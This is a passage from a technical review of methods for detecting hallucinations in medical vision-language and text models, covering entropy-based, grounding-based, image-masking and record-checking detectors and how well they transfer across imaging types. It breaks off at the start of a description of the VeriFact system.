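Two complete radiology reports rarely have the same meaning, so grouping them by meaning would put nearly every report in its own group. RadFlag (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2025), which ReXTrust outperformed on chest X-ray findings, compares single claims instead. The report model writes several reports on the same image at different temperatures, and a separate language model checks how consistently they support each claim. The detector flags claims whose support falls below a calibrated threshold. For example, if only two of ten sampled reports mention a fracture, the fracture is suspect. The detector flags the whole report if the number of flagged sentences passes a second threshold.

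RadFlag trains no classifier, but someone has to choose a temperature for each new model. According to the preprint *RadFlag* (2024), the researchers read sample reports to find a temperature that gave varied but coherent text. They settled on 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog, though both models write the same kind of report. Choosing the temperature requires no hallucination labels. The claim threshold may also need recalibrating for each new model.

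### Distorting or removing the image

Sampling cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. Liao and colleagues attribute many such errors in medical vision-language models to strong expectations learned from text, which lead a model to give the same answer whatever the picture contains. Their earlier method, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), therefore compares the answers to the original image with the answers to a distorted one. UniVRSE, its successor, works as follows:

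1. Make mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness, sample answers and compute the probability of each meaning.
2. Add noise that hides fine detail in the image, and repeat the sampling.
3. Contrast the two sets of probabilities to strengthen the influence of the image, and take the entropy of the result.

Liao and colleagues first split a report into claims and write a question to verify each one. For the same purpose, *VIHD* (2026) finds the model's layers that depend most on the image and intervenes in them while the model generates text.

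Adding noise to an image may change a model's output probabilities too little to help a detector. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities that four medical models computed with real and with noisy images, and found correlations between 0.938 and 0.999. Removing the image lowered the correlations to between 0.777 and 0.975.

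Their own method, CEBaG, therefore uses removal. The model writes an answer *r* of *L* tokens once, then computes the probability of that same answer with and without the image. The score combines two quantities:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{std}_j\bigl[\log P(r_j \mid \text{earlier tokens, image, question})\bigr]$$

$$G = \log P(r \mid \text{image, question}) - \log P(r \mid \text{question})$$

$$\mathrm{CEBaG} = \sigma\left(1 + \frac{|G|}{L}\right)$$

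The first, σ, is high when the model is confident of some tokens in the answer and unsure of others. *G* measures how much the image changes the probability of the answer. For example, if a three-token answer has log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1 and −2.5 with the image, and −0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 without it, then σ is 1.13, *G* is −0.9, and the score is 1.13 × 1.3, or 1.47.

The formula uses the size of *G* and ignores its sign, so an image that strongly supports an answer raises the risk score as much as one that contradicts it, which is odd for a hallucination detector. The second factor also contributes little. Averaged over all the experiments, the AUROC was 0.670 for σ alone and 0.679 for the full score.

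Asadi and colleagues compared CEBaG with four other methods on four medical vision-language models. The table gives the mean AUROC over the models for each data set, and the range of the individual results:

| Method | VQA-RAD, open questions | VQA-RAD, all questions | SLAKE | PathVQA | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.31–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52–0.64 |
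| RadFlag | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.66 |
| VASE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.68 |
| CEBaG | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.82 |

SLAKE, like VQA-RAD, contains radiology images. CEBaG has no settings to tune, and the other methods used the settings from their original papers, so none of them was tuned on the test data. The results are therefore fair evidence of how well a fixed formula transfers to new images, and most of them are poor. Semantic entropy, RadFlag and VASE beat chance almost everywhere, but rarely by much. RadFlag's mean AUROC here, on short answers, is only 0.578, compared with 0.800 on findings in full X-ray reports in the ReXTrust experiment. The model, the task and the labels all differ between the two tests, so any of them could explain the gap.

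Average token probability is a worse detector than its mean score suggests, because the direction of the signal reverses between models. On PathVQA it scored 0.751 with LLaVA-Med, where wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities, and 0.305 with HuatuoGPT-Vision, where they tended to have higher ones.

The researchers also built a version of CEBaG with an adjustable weight. They used the test labels to choose the best weight for each combination of model and data set, which raised the mean AUROC to 0.719. But the best weight ranged from −5 to 2.75, so a weight tuned on one data set could worsen detection on another. The best single weight across all combinations recovered less than a quarter of the gain.

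CEBaG's high scores on pathology should be read with some caution because the labels come from GREEN, the radiology metric that *MAGIC* also used. Liao and colleagues report that GREEN is markedly less reliable outside radiology. *MAGIC*'s trained probe still scored higher on PathVQA for MedGemma-4B (0.834 against 0.719 for CEBaG), although the two studies may not have used the same questions. Where labels from the target data exist, training on them seems worth the effort.

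### CHECK and the test on new medical text

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, ran the test that is missing for medical probes: they trained a detector on one body of medical text and applied it to another without retraining. Their system, CHECK, has two parts. One compares statements with a database of clinical trials. The other is a classifier that uses only the probabilities from an ensemble of five language models, at least three of which belong to the Llama family. It works in five steps:

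1. Run the finished answer through each model and record the probabilities it gives at every token.
2. For each model, compute the entropy, the rank of the token that actually appears and the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens.
3. Compute the divergence between each pair of models.
4. Summarise each of these quantities over the whole answer by its mean, variance and three further statistics that describe the shape of the distribution.
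5. Train a classifier on the summaries, using labelled facts and hallucinations.

The divergence in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(x_i)\log\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0 when two models give the same probabilities. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives each 0.5, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Entropy is useful for detecting errors where a model is uncertain, and divergence for errors where one model is confident and the others are not.

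The training data came from Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. When the model received only a trial's title, 31% of its answers were hallucinations, compared with 0.3% when it had a curated summary. The same model also labelled the answers by checking them against the database. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained the classifier on answers from both conditions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out answers.

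This design creates a possible shortcut, because nearly all the hallucinations come from the title-only condition and most of the facts come from the summary condition. If the training set kept the proportions the paper reports for the two conditions, flagging every title-only answer would give an AUROC of about 0.85 without checking any facts. Answers written from a title alone may well be vaguer than answers written from a summary, and the classifier could have learned that difference. The researchers also split the data at random by answer, so answers about the same trial can appear in both training and test data.

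The frozen test used a different subject and writer, which makes such a shortcut less likely to work. It covered 60 disorders from UMLS, the US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of medical concepts. GPT-4o wrote paragraphs about them from reference text, then rewrote each paragraph to make it false while keeping its style and length. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96, slightly higher than on the trial answers. The reported results cover 140 paragraphs, although the full benchmark has 840.

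The threshold did not transfer as well as the ranking. On the trial answers, the classifier caught 66% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 4% of facts. On the UMLS paragraphs, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 21%.

Performance also fell when the researchers split the paragraphs into single claims. The AUROC was 0.90 for claims about trials and 0.76 for claims about UMLS disorders. Claim-level performance matters more for clinical use, because a doctor needs to know which sentence in a summary is wrong. The researchers suggest that splitting and labelling the claims automatically may have introduced errors.

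The UMLS test probably makes detection too easy, because GPT-4o was told to create the false paragraphs by replacing true statements with false ones. Other models may assign the replacements low probability simply because they have learned the true versions, whereas a model that hallucinates usually writes something to which it assigns high probability. The direction that Lee and colleagues found in planted errors was no better than chance on errors a model had made itself, and nobody has shown that CHECK avoids this problem on UMLS topics.

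CHECK's further tests are weaker evidence for transfer, because the researchers trained new classifiers for them. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice US medical licensing questions, the AUROC was 0.95, but the "hallucinations" were the wrong answer options. On HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, GPT-4o again rewrote its own answers to make them false. A classifier based on three Llama models labelled 98.4% of the answers correctly. But GPT-4o, asked five times whether an answer contained a hallucination, was right by majority vote 96.2% of the time, so the planted errors were easy to find.

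A further paper on CHECK, *Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations*, adds summaries of radiology reports and more recent models, including GPT-5, and reports AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98. In the radiology task, the model summarizes the radiologist's written report and does not need the X-ray, so a detector can do well without being able to tell whether the original report matches the image.

CHECK supports only the claim that a frozen classifier can rank true and false paragraphs on new medical subjects when both the source and the target are text and the errors in the target are synthetic. Its features could in principle extend to images, using an ensemble of vision-language models, but the divergence formula requires all the models to assign probabilities to the same tokens, which limits the choice of models. Because these models would have different probability patterns from the original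 five, the classifier would probably need retraining.

### Response length as a detector

Some of the signal in these methods may come from output length, a much simpler measure than entropy. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) collected 15,408 outputs from six vision-language models on 856 chest X-rays and found that the number of characters in an output predicted whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.782 over all models and reached 0.908 for InternVL2. Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402.

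A longer answer has more chances to be wrong. If each statement has an independent 5% risk of error, an answer with 20 statements has a 64% risk of containing at least one error. Wang and Li label whole outputs, so length would predict their labels even if every statement were equally reliable. They also count omissions as hallucinations.

Much of the effect comes from the mix of tasks. Each model had to describe the image, suggest possible diagnoses and answer a targeted yes-or-no question with a brief explanation. Among the models that generate free text, requests for diagnoses produced long answers, of which at least 96.5% contained a hallucination, while targeted questions produced short answers with rates between 20.8% and 65.0%. Within each task, the AUROC of length was lower than for InternVL2 overall:

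| Task | AUROC of response length |
|---|---|
| Suggest possible diagnoses | 0.789 |
| Describe the image | 0.645 |
| Answer a targeted question | 0.449 |

Length is useless in the last task, where the answers are all short. It would also be useless for outputs of a fixed length, such as a one-line classification of a genetic variant or a discharge form with set fields. If every output had the same length, AUROC would be 0.5, as for any constant score. If the lengths varied slightly, the score might depend on irrelevant details such as the length of a drug's name.

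A fixed length threshold would fail even more visibly. Wang and Li's best cut-off was 745 characters, with a sensitivity of 68.7% and a specificity of 89.3%. If a hospital's discharge template always produced about 2,000 characters, a detector with this cut-off would flag every summary. If the hospital's variant reports always had 300 characters, the detector would flag none of those reports.

The result is still useful as a baseline. More complicated detectors can also pick up length, since long answers contain more findings that can differ between sampled reports and more tokens that can be predicted with low confidence. A study that reports good transfer should show that its detector beats a character count on the target data, preferably within each task.

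### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

If a model answers "pleural effusion" ten times out of ten for an X-ray that shows none, its semantic entropy is 0. A correct answer repeated ten times also has a semantic entropy of 0, so no threshold can separate the two. RadFlag has the same problem because every sampled report supports the false claim. Token entropy also has this problem if the model gives each word a probability close to 1.

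Confident errors are common in medical image questions. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general-purpose vision-language models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They asked each question 20 times, grouped answers with the same meaning and measured confidence by the level of agreement. Every model was overconfident, with mean confidence between 19 and 34 percentage points above accuracy. Larger models were no better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B had a mean confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 65.1%, compared with 86.0% and 56.2% for its 2-billion-parameter version.

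Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably detect hallucinations. Byun and colleagues tried several prompts, including step-by-step reasoning, and found that none consistently improved calibration. In *HalluCXR*, Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained hallucinations.

Overconfidence seems to be worst on the questions that matter most clinically. In Wienholt and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 answered 31 of the 125 questions about abnormalities consistently enough to pass the 0.3 threshold, and 28 of those answers were wrong. On questions about which organ an image shows, 83.6% of the answers that passed were right. How well entropy works on a new data type will therefore depend on how many of the model's errors on that data are confident, which nobody can tell from entropy's performance on the old data.

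Recalibration improves the probabilities but does not change the ranking. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that converts confidence into a probability of being correct. This reduced the expected calibration error of the models' stated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042, averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AUROC did not change, because the curve preserves the order of the scores. Fitting the curve required labelled questions from the same benchmarks, so a hospital would need its own labels.

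A detector can change the ranking only if it uses information that agreement between answers does not contain. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score that measures whether an answer depends on the image, and mean AUROC over the eight models rose by 5.3 percentage points. The gain was larger on open questions than on closed ones, such as those with yes-or-no answers, where AUROC did not improve for some models. On open questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.750.

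Comparing several models, as CHECK does, can also find confident errors, but only if the models make different ones. Wang and Li measured how often pairs of models hallucinated on the same questions, using a coefficient that ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The highest value was for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, a commercial and an open model from different developers, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their classifier will miss false statements that come from the models' shared training data, and rely on the trial database to catch them.

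### What each signal needs

The signals differ in the access they need to the model:

| Signal | Token probabilities | Repeated answers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Yes | No | None |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | No | Yes | A model that compares meanings |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | Yes | Yes | A model that compares meanings |
| RadFlag | No | Yes | Control of the temperature and a model that compares claims |
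| VASE | Yes | Yes | A distorted copy of the image and a model that compares meanings |
| CEBaG | Yes | No | A second pass without the image |
| CHECK's classifier | Yes, from several models | No | Labelled training examples |
| Response length | No | No | None |

A hospital that uses a closed model can almost always ask it the same question again, so counting-based semantic entropy and RadFlag are the easiest methods to install. But repetition costs money. Wienholt and colleagues estimated $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, including $0.61 to compare the 15 answers with one another. A discharge summary with 40 claims would cost far more if the detector had to sample and compare answers for each claim. CHECK can work without the original model's probabilities because its own ensemble recomputes them from the finished text.

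Most of these methods could run on health records without changing their formulas. CEBaG and VASE are exceptions because they alter the image, but a developer could instead remove the clinical notes and measure how much the probability of the summary changes. None of these studies tried this. The scores could still mean something different for health records, because a summary that copies its source closely may have very low entropy even where it copies the wrong patient's result. For models that read DNA directly, the probabilities describe how likely a sequence is, not whether a statement about it is true.

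## Checking statements against images, and differences between imaging types

Entropy does not reveal errors that a model repeats with confidence. A detector that checks statements against the image can catch these errors, as long as it interprets the image more accurately than the model that made them.

In an early attempt, *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark, Med-HallMark, and a trained detector, MediHallDetector. The benchmark has 7,341 questions and report requests about radiology images. Doctors sorted models' answers into correct statements and five levels of hallucination, from "catastrophic", such as inventing a lesion on a normal image, to "minor", such as mistaking the type of scan. MediHallDetector is a vision-language model fine-tuned to do the same sorting. On 300 answers from three models, its accuracy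 was 84% for catastrophic hallucinations and 70% for correct statements. Med-HallMark supplied both the test questions and training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector works on new images.

MediHallDetector also needs the correct answer as an input, along with the image, the question and the model's answer. It can grade models on a benchmark but cannot check a report on a new patient, because nobody has the correct answer yet.

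### Locating the claimed finding

Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, do without the correct answer. Their detector, CounterVHD, relies on a grounding model, which takes a phrase and draws a box around the matching part of an image. It works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts every structure or finding in the response that should be visible, such as "left kidney".
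2. The grounding model draws a box for the phrase and gives it a confidence *s⁺* between 0 and 1.
3. A knowledge base supplies a counterfactual, a related phrase that should belong somewhere else, such as "right kidney". The grounding model draws a box for that too, with confidence *s⁻*.
4. The detector measures the overlap of the two boxes as intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
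5. It computes a score and flags the phrase if the score is above a threshold.

The score is

$$U = 1 - (s^{+} - \mathrm{IoU}\cdot s^{-})$$

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the grounding model several times with some randomness and averaged the overlap between the resulting boxes. They also tried using the model's probabilities for the box coordinates.

In one example from Song and colleagues, a response correctly reports a brain tumour. The grounding model finds the tumour with a confidence of 0.839 and finds nothing for the counterfactual, "a normal brain", so *U* is 0.161. In another example, a response wrongly reports a normal right kidney. The confidence is 0.536 for the kidney and 0.954 for the counterfactual, "thoracic cavity", and *U* is 0.815, which implies an overlap of about 0.37. Without the counterfactual, *U* would be 0.464, below their suggested threshold of about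 0.6, and the detector would have missed the error.

When confidence came from repeated boxes, removing the counterfactual lowered AUROC from 0.881 to 0.357. An AUROC of 0.357 means that the boxes agreed more closely for hallucinated findings than for real ones. When confidence came from coordinate probabilities, removing the counterfactual lowered AUROC only from 0.876 to 0.840. *U* is not a probability, although the paper treats it as one, because it can exceed 1. If *s⁺* is 0.3, *s⁻* is 0.9 and the boxes coincide, *U* is 1.6.

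Song and colleagues tested the detector on 1,904 pairs of images and reports from four vision-language models. About half of the reports contained a planted hallucination. The table gives the mean over the four models, with the detection rate first and then precision, the share of flagged reports that were hallucinated:

| Method | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting GPT-5.1 | 67%, 61% | 73%, 67% |
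| UniHD | 86%, 57% | 81%, 47% |
| FaithScore | 54%, 64% | 42%, 66% |
| CounterVHD | 62%, 63% | 95%, 92% |

CounterVHD is excellent on MRI but mediocre on CT, where flagging reports at random would give a precision of about 50%. The paper claims the highest precision on both image types, but in its results CounterVHD's precision on CT is not the highest for two of the four models.

UniHD and FaithScore caught more hallucinations on CT than on MRI, so CT images do not seem to be harder to check in general. The grounding model may be worse at finding structures on CT, or the planted errors may differ between the two sets. Grounding accuracy for each image type would help settle this, but Song and colleagues do not report it.

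The results are better evidence for transfer between report-writing models. The grounding model stayed the same for all four, and the detection rate varied by only about three percentage points on CT and five on MRI. However, the grounding model's training images came from the same collection as the test images. The planted hallucinations also used mutually exclusive labels, as CounterVHD's own counterfactuals do, so the test may suit this detector better than a model's natural errors would.

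### Hiding the evidence and asking again

CoEV, the method in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), instead covers the boxed region with black pixels and prompts the original model to describe the image again. If the claim disappears, it probably depended on what was in that region, but if it persists, the model was probably relying on what such images usually show. CEBaG applies a similar idea to the whole image rather than only the place where the evidence should be.

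CoEV combines this test with a judgement of whether the claim is factually correct, which gives four outcomes:

| | Claim disappears | Claim persists |
|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | Grounded | Hallucination: correct, but apparently not based on the image |
| Factually incorrect | Hallucination: the model misread the image | Hallucination: the model ignored the image |

It seems too strict to count a claim that persists as a hallucination if the claim is correct. If a patient has fluid around both lungs and the box covers only one side, a good model should still report the fluid.

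Zhou and colleagues tested CoEV with four models on four data sets. Three contain only chest X-rays, and the fourth, VQA-RAD, contains several kinds of radiology image. The abstract reports average gains over the next-best method of 3.0 percentage points in the area under the precision-recall curve and 3.9 points in AUROC. However, the results section gives an AUROC gain of 3.1 points, and subtracting the best competing score from CoEV's in each of the 16 tests gives an average of about 3.0.

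The absolute scores matter more to a hospital than these gains. AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.77 for answers to questions, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 for reports. The masking test also contributed little. On MIMIC-CXR reports, adding it to the factual check raised F1 from 0.599 to 0.611.

An overlapping team revised the method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). CoEV could check only positive findings, so it would miss a false "No focal consolidation". The revised method, CLEAR, also checks negative and normal statements. It blurs the region instead of blacking it out, and blurs the whole image if the grounding model finds no region. It then measures how closely any statement in the new response matches the original claim, and how much the blurring reduces the match between image and claim. A small model combines these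 measurements into a risk score.

CLEAR's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 across 16 combinations of model and data set, and was higher than that of VASE, the entropy method that distorts the image, in 14 of them. On 200 phrases, half of which the researchers had made false with a small edit such as swapping left and right, its AUROC was 0.80 for reports and 0.82 for answers to questions.

The scores in the two papers are not comparable, even for the same model and data set. For LLaVA-Med's reports on MIMIC-CXR, VASE has an AUROC of 0.593 in the CoEV paper and 0.743 in the CLEAR paper. That 15-point difference is much larger than CoEV's lead over VASE (2.6 points) or CLEAR's (4.8 points). Differences in labelling may explain much of it. Zhou and colleagues took their labels from GREEN, whereas Zou and colleagues asked two language models to compare each response with the reference and kept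 only the labels on which the models agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

### What a new imaging type requires

For a new imaging type, developers most clearly have to replace the grounding model. CLEAR uses MAIRA-2, which Microsoft built for chest X-ray reports, and there is no reason to expect it to find a tumour on a pathology slide. The steps that extract claims, query the model again and compare its responses could stay largely as they are, because they handle text.

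The grounding model is rarely the only specialised part. CounterVHD's knowledge base must specify which structures cannot overlap on the same image, and CLEAR needs a model that can score how well an image matches a phrase. CLEAR also converts its measurements to percentiles, separately for each combination of model and data set. This requires a batch of outputs from the target, as does Alansari and colleagues' rescaling for Arabic.

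Detectors built for a single specialty can take still more work to adapt. *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) describes a system for eye images, with an image encoder tuned on photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The system checks claims against a graph of 47,832 ophthalmic terms and 156,294 relations between them. Without retrieval from this graph, its factuality score fell by 9.4 percentage points on one set of retinal photographs. To use the system for chest CT, developers would have to replace both the encoder and the graph.

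A better grounding model would not help with findings whose evidence has no single location. An irregular heart rhythm, for example, shows across the whole trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG). A box around it would cover everything, so masking the box would also remove the evidence for every other claim. Zou and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that correct statements about diffuse or absent findings may change little when the detector disturbs one region.

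CT and MRI scans raise another difficulty because they consist of many slices, while CounterVHD draws a flat box on one image. If a report correctly describes a nodule visible only on another slice, the detector may flag the statement as a hallucination.

### How much error rates differ between imaging types

Several studies compare imaging types directly, but most measure how often models make errors rather than how well a detector finds them. These can differ, since models could make many errors on one type of image, all of them easy to detect.

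The benchmark by Cao and Peng has between 192 and 222 questions for each of five image types. Mean accuracy over ten models ranged from 40.4% on pathology to 48.3% on MRI. Accuracy varied much more by kind of question, averaging 64.8% when the models had to notice that a question did not fit the image, but only 15.8% when the question contained an explicit false suggestion.

This affects the comparison between image types, because the mix of questions is uneven. ECG has 31 questions with a false suggestion and CT has 60. The last column below shows the accuracy each image type would have if only the mix of questions mattered, calculated from the average accuracy on each kind of question:

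| Image type | Mean accuracy | Expected from the questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| CT | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| Chest X-ray | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| ECG | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Pathology | 40.4% | 42.5% |

On this calculation, ECG is the hardest type for these models, even though pathology has the lowest raw accuracy.

MRI was the easiest imaging type in this benchmark but the hardest in a study by radiologists in Aachen. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 60 MRI images, 60 CT images and 60 radiographs, with and without clinical information. Two radiologists checked the 2,520 responses and found hallucinations in 78.3% of those for MRI, 73.9% for radiographs and 71.7% for CT. The difference between MRI and CT was statistically significant, but rates varied more between models, from 51.7% to 82.8%. Adding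 the patient's age, sex and symptoms lowered the overall rate from 83.5% to 67.4%.

These models date from early 2025 or before. The cases all came from one hospital, and each consisted of a single image that clearly showed the problem. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how current systems would perform on complete scans. Together with Cao and Peng's results, they suggest that the difficulty of an imaging type depends on the model and the question.

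Rates like these still matter when setting a detector's threshold. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones on both MRI and CT. At the error rates in Aachen, its precision would be 94% on MRI and 91% on CT, so users would notice little difference. But 47% of the MRI responses it did not flag would contain a hallucination, compared with 39% for CT.

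Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, come closer to testing detection because their models have to judge statements that someone else wrote. The benchmark uses 12,500 PET/CT studies from a hospital in Vietnam. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and CT shows the anatomy. Each image comes with a true or false statement from one of four steps in a diagnosis: naming the anatomy, finding a lesion, describing its features and reaching a conclusion. F1 for statements in English was as follows:

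| Model | Anatomy | Lesion | Features | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MedM-VL 2D (medical) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| M3D (medical, reads 3D scans) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

In the last two steps, half of the statements are false, so a checker that flagged every statement would have an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o and Gemini score only slightly higher, and both medical models score lower. A detector that works well on anatomy, as CounterVHD does for some MRI findings, could therefore fail on lesion size or diagnosis.

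The way the researchers presented the images also had a large effect. Qwen3-VL-4B's F1 on lesion features was 0.20 when it received PET and CT as separate images, and 0.62 when it received the same scans as one overlaid image, as doctors usually view them. A detector could thus lose accuracy when a hospital changes how it exports its scans, even if the patients and scanner stay the same.

Explanations can mislead a checker too. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of false statements when they appeared alone, but 70% when they came with a clinician's plausible but incorrect rationale. Rationales written by a language model did not have this effect on Gemini. None of the models in the benchmark learned to detect hallucinations on one imaging type before checking another, so these results do not measure transfer either.

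### Errors in the image itself

All these detectors rely on the image being accurate. Hospitals can shorten an MRI scan by collecting less data, or lower the radiation dose of a CT scan, then use AI software to reconstruct a clear image. The software fills the gaps with patterns it learned from other patients. According to *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, it can add anatomy the patient does not have or remove a real abnormality.

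A text detector cannot find such an error because the software outputs an image, which has no sentences or word probabilities to analyze. Checking a later report against the reconstructed image could make matters worse. If the software has added a lesion, a report that mentions the lesion will agree with the image, and a grounding model will find the lesion at the location given in the report.

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes a method for this problem. Its name comes from Fourier ring correlation, which measures how well two images agree at each level of detail. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* expands the "s" as "spectral", but the method itself works by scanning pairs of small patches:

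1. Take the AI-reconstructed image and an image of the same anatomy from another reconstruction method.
2. Cut both into small patches at the same positions.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to each patch, which breaks it down into wave patterns from coarse to fine.
4. Group patterns of similar fineness into rings, and compute the correlation between the two patches in each ring.
5. Find the level of detail at which the correlation drops below a cut-off.
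6. Flag the patch if the drop comes too early, at a coarser level of detail than a second threshold allows.

For ring *qᵢ*, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{FRC}(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q \in q_i} \hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^{*}(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_1(q)|^2\,\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

Here *f̂₁* and *f̂₂* are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. As a simplified example, suppose a ring has two components, with values of 3 and 4 in one patch and 5 and 0 in the other. The correlation is 15 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.6. If the second patch had values of 6 and 8, the correlation would be 1, because differences in overall strength don't affect the result.

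The researchers applied the method to MRI from incomplete data, CT from a reduced number of views, and software that sharpens CT images. They tuned its settings before applying it to test images. The formula is the same for both imaging types, but the correlation cut-off is about 0.75 for MRI and 0.5 for CT, so a value of 0.6 would count as agreement on CT but not on MRI.

The method also depends on the second image. If both reconstructions miss the same tumour, their patches can match perfectly. If the patches differ, the correlation does not show which reconstruction is wrong or whether the difference matters for the patient.

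### One taxonomy and one detector

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* proposes combining three existing taxonomies to cover errors in both images and text. A radiology scheme by Brooks and Anastasio classifies errors by origin, distinguishing those caused by faulty data from content the model fabricates. The DREAM Report classifies errors in nuclear medicine, such as false tracer uptake. MediHall, the scheme behind Med-HallMark, rates severity. A false bright spot on a PET scan would then get three labels, for its origin, physical type and clinical consequences.

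Keeping these questions apart is sensible, and a shared set of labels would make it easier to compare detectors across imaging types. But the proposal does not test whether experts would apply the labels consistently. It also treats MediHall as a pure scale of severity, with tiers such as "serious" and "moderate". Med-HallMark's own categories mix severity with type of error ("attribute" hallucinations) and cause ("prompt-induced" hallucinations). Developers would have to relabel the existing data before using the combined scheme.

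The same review concludes that no single detection method works well in all clinical settings. This is almost certainly true across reconstructed images and written reports, because their detectors need different inputs. It is less certain across statements about different types of image. The review scores five families of methods from 1 to 5 on criteria such as precision and ease of automation, but the scores are its own synthesis of the literature, and no experiment ran all five on the same images.

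## Detecting errors in output based on health records

Much of a health record is text, so a language model can compare a claim with it without using a grounding model to locate the evidence. But busy people write these records, so they can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

### What each part of a record can settle

Free-text notes can confirm or refute claims about events and the reasons for them. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model wrote that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. A checker can catch this hallucination only by reading several short entries together.

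Coded tables hold diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions as standard codes with dates. Here a hallucination is a claim that no row supports, such as a claim that a doctor prescribed a drug when the table lists no such prescription. A prescription row can show that a doctor prescribed a drug, but not that the patient took it. Similarly, a diagnosis code does not prove that the patient had the disease, because a clinic may enter the code to justify a test that then rules the disease out.

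Claims about measurements often describe a trend. To check "her creatinine rose steadily", a detector needs every reading in the period, with times and units. It also needs a rule for how closely a claim must match the record. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, a language model explained why patients might come back to the emergency department, and human evaluators checked each item it cited. For a heart rate of 120, they accepted that value or a close approximation. An automatic detector would need a separate tolerance for each measurement, because a difference of 1 is trivial for heart rate but can be dangerous for potassium.

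### Supported but false, unsupported but true

If a record does not mention vomiting, the patient may not have vomited, or nobody may have written it down. How strongly the absence suggests an error depends on how reliably doctors record that kind of fact. Suppose 90% of claims of some kind are true, false ones never appear in the record, and doctors record 95% of the true ones. A claim missing from the record then has a 31% chance of being true. If doctors record only 30% of the true ones, the chance is 86%. Doctors record amputations more reliably than headaches, so a claimed amputation that is missing from the record is much stronger evidence of an error than a missing headache.

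The problem is worst for patients who are new to a hospital. Chung and colleagues point out that if a patient's earlier records are held elsewhere, a checker would mark much of an accurate summary as unaddressed.

The opposite error arises when the record supports a false claim. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so "takes warfarin" can stay in the record for weeks after the patient stopped taking it. Chung and colleagues warn that an error can also remain in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in a newer one, and that their system may retrieve the old version and treat it as true. The system removes exact duplicates, but not copies with even one changed word. If one note records a penicillin allergy and another records none, a checker that looks for supporting passages can also find support for either claim.

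*A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) treats errors in clinical records and model hallucinations as overlapping problems. Of the 55 studies reviewed, 13 dealt with errors and 15 with hallucinations. The overlap will matter more as hospitals file AI-written notes, because an undetected hallucination in one note becomes supporting evidence for the next summary.

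### Checking a summary claim by claim

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built, compares a summary with the patient's own notes, much as CHECK compares answers with a trial database. It works in four steps:

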